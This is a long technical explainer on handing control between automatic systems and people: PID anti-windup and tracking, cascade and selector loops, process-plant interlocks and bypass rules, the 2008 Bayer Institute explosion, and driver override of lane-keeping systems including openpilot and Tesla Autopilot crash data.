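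The same formula also prevents windup because it depends only on the gap between the computed output and the one applied, whether a person or a mechanical stop caused it. *Development of Anti-windup PI Control and Bumpless Control Transfer Methodology* (2019) tests both uses on a simulated controller for a nuclear plant's feedwater. Back-calculation prevented windup, and tracking gave a smooth change between manual and automatic at full reactor power.

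A simpler protection, used in Rockwell's older PID instruction, is to freeze the integral while the output is at its maximum or minimum. This needs no tracking time, but it helps only when the output reaches a limit set in the controller. If the valve sticks at 70 percent, the controller may go on integrating for a long time before its output reaches 100 percent. Tracking based on the valve's measured position begins to correct the integral as soon as that position differs from the controller's output.

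Engineers still disagree about the best tracking time. A common rule sets Tt equal to Ti when there is no derivative action. In *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026) searched for the best value in simulations where a temporary disturbance pushed the actuator to its limit. The best Tt was always shorter than Ti. When the actuator fell only slightly short of what the process needed, resetting the integral immediately worked best.

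They measure the shortfall as the share of the required extra output that the actuator can't supply. If the tank normally needs 60 percent and a disturbance raises this to 120, the controller needs 60 extra points and is missing 20, or one third. Suppose the controller makes the tank respond twice as fast as it would on its own. One of the paper's simpler rules then gives an immediate reset. If the disturbance instead raised the need to 180 percent, two thirds of the extra output would be missing, and the rule would give a tracking time of about 39 seconds for a Ti of 100.

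These results come from simulations of simple processes with a delay, and from disturbances that ended. Caparroz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a very short tracking time reset the integral too quickly and made control much worse. Åström and Murray warn that measurement noise can cause unwanted resets if the correction is too strong. The new rules give good reason to question setting Tt equal to Ti by habit, but an engineer should still test a shorter value on the actual loop.

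Critics of the conditioning technique also called it "short-sighted" because the process could overshoot when the actuator hit one limit and then the opposite one. Vrančić and colleagues tested this by comparing a PI controller that used the technique with a purely proportional controller, which has no memory and can't wind up. They tuned the two to respond almost identically without limits. When they limited the output in both directions, both controllers overshot by practically the same amount. The test used one simulated process and a high gain of 50, but it is good evidence that the limits caused the overshoot, not the technique. Vrančić and colleagues suggest lowering the gain or smoothing setpoint changes.

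### When one controller sets another's setpoint

In a cascade, an outer controller supplies the setpoint of an inner one, so if a person takes over the inner loop, the outer controller's output has no effect. Rockwell's documentation for the PPID block describes a tank heated by a steam jacket. The outer controller measures the liquid's temperature and calculates how much steam the tank needs. The inner controller measures the steam flow and moves the valve to supply that amount. If the steam supply weakens, the inner loop opens the valve further before the liquid has time to cool. For this to work, the inner loop has to respond faster than the outer one.

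Suppose the outer controller has set the inner controller's setpoint to 500 kilograms of steam an hour. An operator takes the inner controller out of cascade and raises its setpoint to 650. The outer controller can no longer influence the flow, but it still responds to the temperature error and can wind up. Even if its output stayed at 500, the inner setpoint would drop by 150 when the operator restored the cascade.

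The outer controller therefore has to initialise, which means matching its output to the setpoint the inner controller is actually using. Rockwell's block uses two signals for this, one showing whether the inner controller is available for cascade control and the other carrying its current setpoint. While the inner controller is unavailable, the outer one copies the setpoint of 650 to its output. When the operator restores the cascade, the outer controller adjusts the flow starting from 650.

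The copied setpoint may not match the actual flow if the operator puts the inner controller in manual and moves the valve directly. For example, the inner setpoint may still be 500 while the flow is 650. The outer controller would then copy 500, and after the handoff the flow would drift down to that value. Setpoint tracking in the inner controller prevents this by making its setpoint follow the measured flow, so the outer controller copies 650.

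In *RE*, a post on an automation forum, Caro describes this method and another that also counts as bumpless. In the second method, the inner controller keeps the upstream setpoint but omits the proportional and derivative terms from its first calculation. Integral action then closes the gap gradually. According to Caro, all commercial PID controllers offer both methods. The Yokogawa controller has a similar option, in which the inner setpoint follows the upstream value while the controller is temporarily out of cascade.

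The inner loop also has to signal its limits to the outer one. If the steam valve is fully open, raising the steam flow setpoint only winds up the outer controller. In Rockwell's block, the inner controller sends a signal when it reaches a limit, and the outer controller stops moving its output in that direction. Emerson's *Key Features of the DeltaV PID Function Block* (2022) describes a continuous method. The outer controller's integral responds to the actual steam flow, so it grows more slowly when the inner loop is slow to respond.

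The chain can extend to a switch on a motor. In another of Rockwell's examples, a controller holds the level in a water tank by setting the speed of a pump. If service staff put the motor in Hand and run it from the local panel, a sensor sends the actual speed back to the software that drives the motor. That software passes the value up to the level controller, which tracks it. When the staff return the motor to automatic, the controller starts from the speed at which the motor was running.

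### When several controllers share one actuator

A selector applies one controller's output and ignores the rest. In Rockwell's example, a pumping station on an oil pipeline has three controllers, each of which calculates a speed for the pump. The main controller's speed holds the pressure on the outlet side. The second controller keeps the inlet pressure from falling so low that vapour bubbles form in the pump, and the third keeps the motor from drawing so much current that its drive shuts down. Slowing the pump helps prevent both problems, so a low selector applies the lowest of the three speeds.

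Suppose low inlet pressure holds the pump at 55 percent speed. The outlet pressure is now below its setpoint, so the main controller raises its output. The selector does not pass this output to the pump, so the error remains and the integral winds up, perhaps to 100 percent. When the inlet pressure recovers, the pump speeds up and the outlet pressure rises above its setpoint. The main controller's output then has to fall a long way before the selector chooses it again, and the outlet pressure stays too high until it does.

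To prevent this, the station sends the selected speed back to all three controllers as the value to track. *When are selector control strategies optimal for constrained monotone systems?* (2023) also recommends back-calculation in every competing controller. Skogestad gives the same advice for the three controllers that share the barn's fan, because at most one is active at a time.

Here it is useful to keep some gap between the selected and unselected outputs, which a short tracking time is meant to remove. Rockwell recommends the equivalent of setting Tt equal to Ti, which keeps each unselected controller's output away from the selected one by that controller's gain times its error. If the outlet pressure is three units too low and the gain is 2 percent per unit, the main controller's output settles at 61 percent while the pump runs at 55. The gap closes as the pressure rises, and the main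 controller takes over when the pressure reaches its setpoint, which is when it is needed. With perfect tracking, all three outputs would be almost equal, and a little noise could make the selector switch constantly between them.

Control can also pass between two actuators. In Skogestad's gas separator, a compressor normally holds the pressure at 70 bar. If the compressor reaches full speed and the pressure still rises to 71 bar, a second controller starts to close the feed valve. Between the two setpoints, neither controller should be active. Skogestad warns that a difference of 1 bar may be too small, because both controllers could then act on the pressure and work against each other. This would delay the return to normal production after the compressor had spare capacity. A wider gap also gives a brief disturbance time to pass before the plant has to reduce its feed.

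### What tracking needs

All of these methods need three things:

- **A small, known internal state.** A PI controller has to correct only one number. Filters and predictive terms add others, which can also stop matching the valve's real position, as Caparroz and colleagues point out. Some advanced controllers estimate the state of the whole process from their own commands. Åström and Murray keep that estimate accurate by feeding it the command that was really applied.
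- **A readable actuator position.** The controller needs the tieback signal, the measured motor speed or the valve's actual opening. If a technician turns a valve by hand and it has no position sensor, the controller can only match the last command it knows about. Rockwell's PPID block reports a loop failure if the feedback signal goes bad while the loop is in Hand.
- **A formula that can be inverted.** The designer must be able to work back from the output to the internal state that would produce it. For a PI controller, this takes one subtraction. Caparroz and colleagues describe a general version that inverts the dynamics of the whole controller and needs no tracking time. It is harder to build, especially if the controller has many internal states or its model is uncertain.

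## Interlocks, trips and bypasses in a process plant

A tank can return to automatic control without a jump and still overheat an hour later because its thermometer fails or someone has chosen a dangerous setpoint. Process plants therefore add further protections to hazardous equipment, some of which can overrule the operator as well as the controller. Staff can often suspend these protections temporarily. Engineers call this a bypass, and a plant's safety depends heavily on who can do it and who knows about it.

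### Layers around a reactor

Suppose the heated tank now holds chemicals that give off heat as they react. The heat speeds up the reaction, which then gives off heat faster. Above some temperature the cooling can't keep up, and the reaction runs away.

The ordinary controller holds the tank at 80°C by adjusting steam and cooling water. At 90°C an alarm sounds, and the operator shuts off the feed. At 100°C a separate safety system closes the feed and steam valves and opens the cooling valve fully. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. If the pressure keeps rising, it pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve and the tank vents.

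| Layer | What it does here | What it can overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | Holds 80°C | Nothing, since the operator can switch it to manual |
| Alarm and operator | The operator stops the feed at 90°C | The ordinary controller |
| Safety system | Trips the reactor at 100°C | The operator and the ordinary controller |
| Relief valve | Vents the tank at a set pressure | Everyone, since it takes no commands |

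This design deliberately blocks people from taking some actions. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, lists preventing "automatic or manual control actions which might initiate a hazard" among the functions that control and protection systems normally provide. Further layers, such as water sprays and the fire brigade, only limit the damage after something has escaped.

### Why the safety system has its own parts

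Suppose the controller and the safety system shared one thermometer, and it stuck at 78°C. The controller's integral action would keep opening the steam valve to correct a two-degree error that no longer existed. The safety system would also read 78°C and never trip, so the faulty thermometer would both cause the emergency and disable the protection against it.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industry, therefore calls for the two systems to be independent. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) gives this kind of shared failure as the first of five reasons for separation. Another is that engineers change the ordinary control system far more often, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the safety system. Separation also makes the safety system easier to test, easier to protect from tampering and quicker to analyse.

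The standard limits how much a plant may rely on ordinary control for protection. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on a committee that develops the standard, explains the limit with the example of a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. A trip puts out the flame, but restarting is slow and expensive because staff must purge the firebox and relight it. Some plants therefore delay the trip and first have the ordinary control system turn the flame down to a minimum.

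A plant can count this function as protection, but only as a tenfold reduction in risk, which assumes that it fails one time in ten. Suppose the pump that supplies the tubes fails once in ten years, and the plant also has a high-temperature alarm that fails one time in ten. If the two protections fail independently, a pump failure gets past both about once in 1,000 years, compared with about once in 100 years if both depend on a single part that is out of order one time in ten.

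In any one accident scenario, the ordinary control system can account for at most two items, either the cause and one protection or two protections. If a pump outside the control system fails, the plant can count both the minimum flame and the alarm as protections. If the control loop stopped the flow, the plant can count only one of them. According to Marszal, detailed calculations support a hundredfold risk reduction from two protections that have separate sensors, wiring cards and actuators and share only a central processor, but not a thousandfold reduction from three.

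A backup controller doesn't solve the problem. It takes over only when the system detects a fault in the main controller, and the two share components and software. The standard therefore doesn't treat them as independent.

Safety functions must be independent of ordinary control functions. Physically separate parts are the easiest way to demonstrate this, but complete separation is no longer universal. The 61508 Association describes systems that share a network or an engineer's workstation, and a few that run both functions in the same controller. Certified designs use different hardware or software for the two functions to reduce shared failures. But the same people may then design and maintain both, so the association recommends separate teams, documents and tests.

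### The emergency stop

An emergency stop lets a person override the automatic system. One person can trigger it by hand, according to Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function*, and under the European machinery rules it takes priority over every operating mode.

Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* defines two ways to stop a machine in an emergency. Category 0 cuts power to the actuators immediately, while category 1 keeps the power on as the machine brakes and then cuts it. On an ABB industrial robot, for example, the servo motors bring the arm to a stop and the controller removes their power after about one second, according to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. A category 2 stop leaves the power on afterwards, and wenglor's *Stop Category* rules it out for dangerous situations.

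Cutting the power at once doesn't depend on a working motor drive, and it suits a machine that stops quickly by itself. A heavy centrifuge might coast for minutes without power, but its drive could brake it much sooner, so category 1 is probably safer there.

Guidance hosted by the European Commission requires an emergency stop to be as quick as possible without creating further risks. In the example reactor, cutting all the power would also stop the cooling pump, so a good emergency stop would shut off the feed and steam but leave the cooling running.

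Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes the emergency stop as a backup, not a main way of reducing risk. Someone has to notice the danger and reach the button in time.

### Inside an interlock

An interlock works without anyone having to notice a problem. Rockwell Automation's *Process Interlocks (PINTLK)* documents a software block that checks up to 32 conditions for one piece of equipment. Its example is a motor that turns the plates of a wood-pulp grinder. One input comes from a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone reaching into the machine, and another shows whether the coolant pressure is high enough.

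The block compares each input with the state an engineer has configured as good, either 0 or 1. If any input differs, the motor stops or cannot start. A broken wire normally reads 0, so a break stops the motor if the good state is 1 but may go undetected if it is 0. The default good state is 0, so an engineer has to consider this for each input.

An engineer can also make a condition latch. If the coolant pressure drops and then recovers, a latched interlock keeps the motor off until someone resets it. Without the latch, the interlock could let the motor start while a technician was still looking for the leak. The block can ignore latching while the motor is stopped, so an operator who breaks the light beam during cleaning doesn't need to reset anything.

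The block records which condition failed first, because one failure often causes others. If a coolant pump fails and the motor stops, several more readings may go bad within seconds, and without this record the operator would not know which fault in the list to start with. If several conditions fail in the same program cycle, the block marks them all as first.

Some conditions can stop the motor without counting as a trip. A full tank, for example, is a normal reason for a filling pump to stop, and nobody needs to investigate it.

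A condition is bypassed only when engineering staff have allowed a bypass for it, maintenance staff have selected that bypass, and bypassing is active on the motor itself. A plant could therefore allow a bypass of the coolant reading but never of the light curtain. Rockwell Automation's *Monitor PINTLK parameter values* explains that the operator's display shows which conditions are bypassed. The PINTLK block runs in ordinary process controllers, so a light curtain that protects people would normally also need its own safety circuit.

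A permissive is similar to an interlock but applies only at the start. For example, operators often start a large pump with its outlet valve closed to reduce the load on the motor, and then open the valve. "Outlet valve closed" works as a permissive because the block ignores it once the pump is running. As an interlock, it would stop the pump as soon as the valve opened. The opposite mistake, such as making coolant pressure a permissive, is more dangerous because the motor would need coolant to start but would keep running after losing it.

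### Rules for a bypass

Plants have legitimate reasons to bypass a protection. A technician may have to calibrate the reactor's safety thermometer, or a reading may be outside its normal range during start-up. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky* reproduces the bypass rules in IEC 61511. Elliott works for Schneider Electric, which sells software for managing bypasses, but the rules come from the standard.

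The plant must use key locks or passwords, backed by management controls, so that only authorised people can activate a bypass. The plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators need a written procedure that covers what to do before and during the bypass and before removing it, and how long it may last. They also need training in when to use a bypass. The standard suggests, but doesn't require, that the system enforce time limits and cap the number of bypasses active at once.

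The procedure might allow a two-hour bypass of the safety thermometer. During that time, the plant could hold the reactor at 70°C and assign one operator to watch a second thermometer and close the feed valve if the reading reaches 85°C. Before removing the bypass, the technician would check that the safety thermometer reads normally, because otherwise the reactor would trip immediately.

### The explosion at Institute, West Virginia

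On August 28, 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) explains how staff came to bypass the interlocks that should have prevented the explosion.

The residue treater, a 4,500-gallon vessel, destroyed leftover methomyl, the pesticide the unit made, so that the plant could burn the waste solvent as fuel. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down. Operators were supposed to fill the treater to about 30 percent with clean solvent, circulate it and heat it to 135°C before adding waste, so that the methomyl would break down soon after it arrived. In a cold vessel, methomyl could accumulate and later break down all at once.

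Interlocks kept the feed valve closed until the temperature, pressure and circulation were right. Bypassing the temperature or pressure interlock required a password that the control-room operators didn't have. More than one operator told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130°C. Despite the password requirement, some had become used to bypassing the temperature interlock and opening the valve by hand when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cool. This had worked because the reaction supplied the remaining heat.

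In August 2008, staff were restarting the unit with a new control system. They were also dealing with a missing valve, a broken valve and badly calibrated instruments. Because of these faults, methomyl that should have formed crystals stayed dissolved, and the waste contained up to 40 percent methomyl instead of the usual 22. Laboratory results from upstream showed that something was wrong, but the staff didn't review them.

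At about 4 a.m. on August 28, an operator opened the feed valve by hand. Nobody had filled the treater with solvent or heated it. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. Waste flowed in at about 1.5 gallons a minute. The night shift didn't tell the day shift, so nobody took the sample that the procedure required.

At 6:14 p.m. an operator started the circulation pump. The liquid was at 60 to 65°C, and about 25 minutes later it began to warm steadily. The heat was coming from the reaction, but the control-room operator thought it was coming from the heater, whose steam valve was closed.

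An error in the new control program stopped the circulation at 10:21 p.m. Less than three minutes later the liquid was at 141°C. A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a familiar problem, and asked two colleagues to check it, then switched to full cooling. The treater exploded at 10:33 as the two colleagues approached. One died at the scene and the other 41 days later. Officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

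The later layers could not make up for the missing interlocks. The alarm left about eight minutes, and investigators concluded that even full cooling could not have stopped the reaction by then. The relief device could handle only contents with less than 2 percent methomyl, and these had at least 40 percent. The original designers had concluded that no relief system could protect the treater at high concentrations. The relief system was therefore never independent of the interlocks.

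The unit also had no separate safety system. A Bayer team noted this in a 2005 hazard analysis, and also noted that operators could make unauthorised changes to the control program. The team did not recommend restricting their access, and elsewhere in the analysis it assumed that the interlocks would be active. The new system had passwords, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome protections during start-up.

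Investigators also blamed poor training, unfinished equipment checks and the upstream faults. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) calls the interlock bypass a principal cause, which seems right because an active temperature interlock would have kept the feed valve closed no matter how much methomyl the waste contained.

The Board's two documents differ on whether managers knew about the earlier bypassing. In the press statement, the Board's investigations manager said that they did. According to the full report, management was too far removed from operations to be aware of it. Supervisors who left their accounts open must at least have known that bypassing was possible.

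After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had already recommended better procedures for temporary bypasses during start-up. In 2011 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that Bayer's hazard analyses specifically examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing protections. Bayer never rebuilt the unit.

### How an interlock can overrule a person and leave people in charge

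A working interlock would have overruled the operator at 4 a.m., enforcing other people's earlier decision that nobody should feed waste into a cold treater. Those people had studied the reaction and written into the procedure that heating a tank with more than 1.3 percent methomyl could cause a runaway. The operators on duty had less information and wrongly believed that there would be little methomyl in the system so early in the start-up.

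This argument works only if the interlock does what those people decided. One reason to trust it is that the rule is simple enough to test. With the treater cold and no waste in the line, a technician can command the feed valve to open and check that it stays closed. The rule compares one temperature with one limit, so a few tests cover nearly everything it can do. An interlock that combined dozens of readings would be much harder to check.

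The trip logic must also stay the same after it is tested. Under IEC 61511, the operator's screen must not allow changes to the safety program. Elliott cites guidance from TÜV, a certification body, to keep the workstation for programming the safety system separate from the tools for bypassing it. A technician using those tools to bypass one thermometer then cannot change the trip logic. Anyone who wants a different limit has to propose it, have it reviewed and test it again.

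An interlock can only block or stop equipment, so the operator still decides everything else, including whether to fix the problem or abandon the start-up.

People can still choose a bad rule. At Institute, the heater apparently couldn't reach the temperature limit, so operators who followed the rule couldn't start the treater. People remain in charge of an interlock only if those who have to work with it can get a bad limit changed.

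### Needless trips

The main objection to strict interlocks is that people stop respecting them if they interfere too often. A trip can stop production for hours, while a bypass may take seconds. After enough false alarms, staff may routinely bypass a protection during startup, and it will then be missing when they need it. The heater at Institute is good evidence for this objection.

The usual response is to remove the cause of the needless trips. Bayer could have installed a stronger heater, or its engineers could have studied whether 125°C was a safe minimum and, if so, lowered the limit through a formal review. Operators could then have started the unit in their usual way, and the valve would still have stayed closed at 60°C. The bypass removed the temperature limit entirely, although the operators needed only ten degrees of leeway.

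IEC 61511 supports this approach by requiring designers to minimise the need for a bypass while hazards are present. One way is to turn a furnace down to a minimum flame before the trip acts. Elliott also recommends keeping records of bypasses, because frequent use can reveal a design fault. The hazard team at Institute was apparently unaware of the heater problem, and might have learned of it from a log showing the same bypass at every start-up.

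However, it can be hard to tell a needless trip from a useful one. During the same start-up, high liquid levels kept stopping the centrifuges that separated methomyl crystals from the solvent. The operators blamed an electrical fault, which did exist, and bypassed the high-level trip. But the levels really were high, because the methomyl had not crystallised and was still in the liquid going to the residue treater.

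## Steering against a lane-keeping system

The driver's steering must override a lane-keeping system, whereas engineers intended the interlock at Institute to overrule the operator. A camera detects the lane markings, a controller computes a steering command, and the power-steering motor turns the front wheels to keep the car near the middle of its lane. The system usually runs with adaptive cruise control, a combination engineers call Level 2 automation, and the driver must supervise both at all times. UN Regulation 157 separately covers cars that drive themselves for a while and then signal the driver to take over.

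A driver can take over the steering without pressing a switch. The driver and the motor turn the same column, so the software has to determine from the force on the wheel whether to transfer authority.

### Measuring the driver's torque

Electric power steering already includes a sensor that can detect an override. It measures the slight twist in a thin bar in the steering column when the driver turns the wheel against the resistance of the tyres. Software converts the twist to torque, or turning force, in newton metres (N·m). A hand pulling with 10 newtons on a rim 0.18 metres from the centre applies 1.8 N·m. The power-steering software uses the torque reading to set how much the motor helps the driver. A lane-keeping system can compare the same reading with a threshold and treat anything above it as an override.

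The bar can also twist when nobody is holding the wheel, because the wheel's inertia resists the motion when the motor turns the column quickly. For a wheel with a moment of inertia of 0.04 kg·m², an angular acceleration of 25 radians per second squared produces a reading of 1 N·m. In OSCC (Open Source Car Control), a project for controlling an ordinary car by computer, the automation's own torque triggered the override detector.

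One remedy is to compare the measured steering angle or torque with the value the software expects, as Lee and Litkouhi (2015) do in *System and method for enhanced steering override detection during automated lane centering*. The expected value can come from a model of how the steering moves when nobody is touching it. A reading of 1 N·m counts as an override only if the model didn't predict it.

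*False positive request detection* (Liu, Yamamoto and Bao, 2025), a Toyota patent, describes a method that checks how fast a road wheel's angle is changing and how far it is from the angle the system commanded. If the software checked only the torque, a pothole that knocks the wheel sideways might look like a driver's request to disengage.

### A threshold can be too low or too high

If the torque threshold is too low, a resting hand cancels the system. An arm hanging from the side of the wheel with 1.5 kilograms of its weight pulls with about 15 newtons, which produces a torque of 2.7 N·m. With a threshold of 2 N·m, this would switch off lane-keeping, and the driver might not notice.

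If the threshold is too high, the driver has to pull hard against the motor. At 8 N·m, the driver has to pull with 44 newtons before the system stops resisting. Until then, the controller may treat the pull as a disturbance, like a crosswind, and cancel it, much as the tank controller cancelled the steam from the operator's hand valve. When the motor suddenly stops resisting, the driver is still pulling with 44 newtons, so the car may swerve in the direction of the pull.

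Designers can require the torque to last for a moment before it counts as an override, so that a brief knock doesn't cancel the system. This also delays a real override, and at 100 km/h a car travels 14 metres in half a second.

Some cars also use the torque reading to check that the driver is holding the wheel. The driver then has to apply enough torque to be detected but not enough to cancel the automated steering. A driver who tugs the wheel in response to a hands-on reminder can easily pull too hard.

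### The 50-newton ceiling

Many countries apply vehicle regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) that limit how much force a driver may need to override automatic or assisted steering. The amendments in *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) set the limit at 50 newtons for automatic steering to avoid a collision and for assisted lane changes that the driver starts with the indicator. For the collision function, the manufacturer must also document how the car stays below the limit. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies the same limit to Level 2 systems.

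The 50-newton limit is a force, so a larger wheel allows more torque. A rim radius of 0.18 metres gives 50 × 0.18 = 9 N·m, while a truck's wheel with a radius of 0.225 metres could need about 11 N·m.

Fifty newtons is roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag and more than three times the pull of the resting arm. Most drivers can pull that hard, but few would want to do it for every small correction. The rule sets a maximum but no minimum, so a manufacturer could choose a threshold that a resting arm exceeds.

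A 2016 draft of Regulation 79 would have required designers to suppress "excessive intervention" by the steering. OICA, the international carmakers' association, asked for objective thresholds instead in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). Engineers might disagree about what is excessive, but they can easily test a limit such as 50 newtons with a force gauge.

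### Braking, accelerating and steering under Regulation 171

Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024. It allows a system to stay active during an override as long as the driver's input has priority. What happens afterwards depends on which control the driver used. Amendments changed two of the rules in September 2025.

| Driver's action | Rule from September 2024 | Change from September 2025 |
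|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed control stops and stays off until the driver takes a separate action | Speed control may return by itself after moderate braking |
| Accelerates harder than the system | Speed control gives way, then resumes | None |
| Steers | Steering assistance gives way at no more than 50 newtons, though the system may allow small corrections, such as avoiding a pothole | Steering also ends a manoeuvre in progress, unless it supports the manoeuvre or is a small correction |

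The original difference between the pedals makes sense because returning to the old speed is more dangerous after braking than after accelerating. A driver who brakes has often seen a hazard, and a system that resumed its old speed would accelerate towards it. After a driver lifts off the accelerator, the system returns to the same maximum speed as before, as ordinary cruise control does, which usually means slowing the car down.

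The accelerator can also affect the steering. A system must not assist above the highest speed limit in the country, so a driver who accelerates past that speed could lose both kinds of assistance. The regulation requires the manufacturer to keep the car controllable when this happens, for example by not ending the steering assistance while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

Steering overrides only the steering assistance, so the regulation does not require speed control to stop. But if the driver switches the whole system off, the car must not automatically change to any other system that continuously controls its speed or steering.

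The amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). Speed control may now return without the driver's action if braking reduced the speed by no more than 30 km/h in two seconds (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). That limit is an average deceleration of about 4.2 m/s². Regulation 171 defines a collision as imminent if avoiding it takes braking of at least 5 m/s², so the exception probably covers most braking short of an emergency.

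This is convenient for a driver who brakes to let another car merge, and removes the risk of forgetting that speed control is off. But a driver who brakes gently for something the sensors have missed may find the car speeding up again. The amendments require the acceleration to be gradual and controllable.

They also allow the system to start lane changes by itself on motorways, and give the driver time to reject them. After a rejection, the system must not start the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent.

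In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft of further amendments. According to UNECE, Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but had reservations about allowing more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres, which could bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) also called the technology risky. Hands-off driving makes the choice of threshold more important, because the driver's first touch of the wheel may already be an override.

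### Cancel, suspend or fade

Suppose a driver passing a wide truck steers half a metre left of the lane's centre, stays there for ten seconds and then relaxes. How the car responds depends on which of three designs it uses.

In a cancel design, the lane-keeping system switches off when the driver's torque passes the threshold and stays off until the driver turns it on again. This prevents it from resuming steering unexpectedly, but a driver who doesn't know it is off may relax after passing the truck, leaving nobody steering.

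A suspend-and-resume design stops assisting while the driver steers and starts again afterwards. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives General Motors' Super Cruise as an example. Assistance resumes, sometimes after a delay, once the driver has returned the car to the centre of the lane and stopped steering. Centring the car brings the controller's error close to zero at the handoff, which helps prevent a sudden correction. But a driver who lets go during the delay, or while the car is still off-centre, has no steering assistance.

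A fade design reduces the motor's steering torque as the driver's torque rises. Suppose the motor can apply up to 3 N·m, and ignores the first 1 N·m of opposing torque from the driver. Above that, its limit falls by 1.5 N·m for each additional newton metre:

limit = 3 − 1.5 × (T − 1)

Here T is the driver's opposing torque, between 1 and 3 N·m. The motor's torque limit is 1.5 N·m when T is 2 N·m and zero when T is 3 N·m. Ignoring normal power-steering assistance, the driver overcomes the motor when T exceeds 1.8 N·m, a pull of 10 newtons at the rim. If the motor kept its full 3 N·m, the driver would need a pull of about 17 newtons.

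*System and method for providing a variable limit* (Radabaugh, 2019), a Fiat Chrysler patent, describes a lane-keeping system that lowers the limit on its steering assistance, but never to zero. Radabaugh argues that older systems were either too weak to hold the lane in a curve or strong enough to make drivers feel they were fighting the car. The new limit falls quickly so that the driver doesn't have to struggle, and can rise more slowly so that the returning assistance doesn't startle anyone. It can also depend on the car's speed and on whether a sensor detects hands on the wheel.

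The system switches off completely only in an evasive or emergency manoeuvre. To detect one, it multiplies the driver's torque by the wheel's turning speed. A sharp swerve gives a high value, but an arm resting on a still wheel gives zero, however much torque it applies.

Fading can cause the same windup as holding a steam valve still. Suppose the lane controller has integral action that adds 0.4 N·m of steering torque per second for each metre of error. After ten seconds at half a metre from the centre of the lane, it has built up 2 N·m to the right. When the driver relaxes, the car could swing past the centre. Radabaugh's design sends the current limit back to the lane controller to prevent this.

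Radabaugh wants the change during a fade to be slight enough that the driver may not notice it, but then the driver can't easily tell how much the motor is contributing. In the example above, an arm resting on the wheel and applying 2.7 N·m would leave the motor only 0.45 N·m in the opposite direction. The car could then run wide in a curve even though the system never switched off.

### A learned driving model behind a small fixed layer

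Openpilot, from the company comma.ai, replaces a car's built-in lane centering and adaptive cruise control. A neural network helps determine how the car should drive, but a much simpler program controls whether the resulting commands may reach the car. This program runs on the panda, a small device that connects openpilot to the car's internal communication network.

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, on comma.ai's blog, describes a variable in the panda called "controls_allowed". Turning on cruise control lets openpilot's commands through, and cancelling cruise control blocks them. Pressing the brake always blocks them immediately. In the version the post describes, pressing the accelerator also blocked them, unless someone changed a setting.

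The panda also limits the commands themselves, because a power-steering motor can overpower a person. According to comma.ai's *Safety* page, moving the car one metre sideways must take at least 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation, which leaves even an attentive driver little time to respond. If the sideways acceleration were constant, the limit would be about 2.5 metres per second squared, or a quarter of gravity.

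The page lists the brake pedal and the cancel button as ways to retake full control, but not the steering wheel. Steering against openpilot can instead gradually reduce its steering command. In the code for Subaru cars, the software calculates a target steering torque, then limits it according to the driver's measured torque. It also reports back the torque it actually applied, which serves the same purpose as a steam valve's tieback signal.

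None of this requires the panda to interpret the road. According to the blog post, openpilot's functional safety doesn't depend on the neural network, so users can replace the network or retune the controls as long as they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. Anyone who changes the safety code must keep and pass the full set of safety tests, and may not use the openpilot name.

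Those tests are possible because the program is small. The documentation for *opendbc*, the library that contains the safety code, describes tests for each supported type of car. Together, these tests must run every line of the safety code at least once. Other checks look for violations of a coding standard common in the car industry. When the panda starts up, it sends nothing to the car until someone selects a safety mode.

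Running every line of code doesn't test every combination of inputs, and the layer can't detect a bad driving decision. If the network mistakes an exit for the main lane and steers gently towards it, the command is within the limits and the panda passes it on, so the driver has to notice and correct the error.

The design also depends on what happens after the panda blocks a command. According to the blog post, in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". This rule is reasonable if the driver is watching the road and ready to steer, but much less convincing if the driver doesn't know the assistance has stopped.

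### Tesla crashes after an accidental override

The best crash evidence on this problem comes from the United States, which is not a party to the agreement behind the UN regulations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which combines lane keeping (Autosteer) with speed control (Traffic-Aware Cruise Control). If a driver steers hard enough, Autosteer switches off but the cruise control can stay on.

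NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. Investigators set aside 489 of them, for reasons such as too little data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and in 145 the car lost grip on a slippery road. The other 111 followed an apparently inadvertent steering override.

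Investigators studied 55 of these 111 crashes in detail. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. Some drivers had exceeded the override threshold and the car had drifted out of its lane. Others had steered intermittently, enough to change the car's direction. The car usually left the road without first hitting another vehicle.

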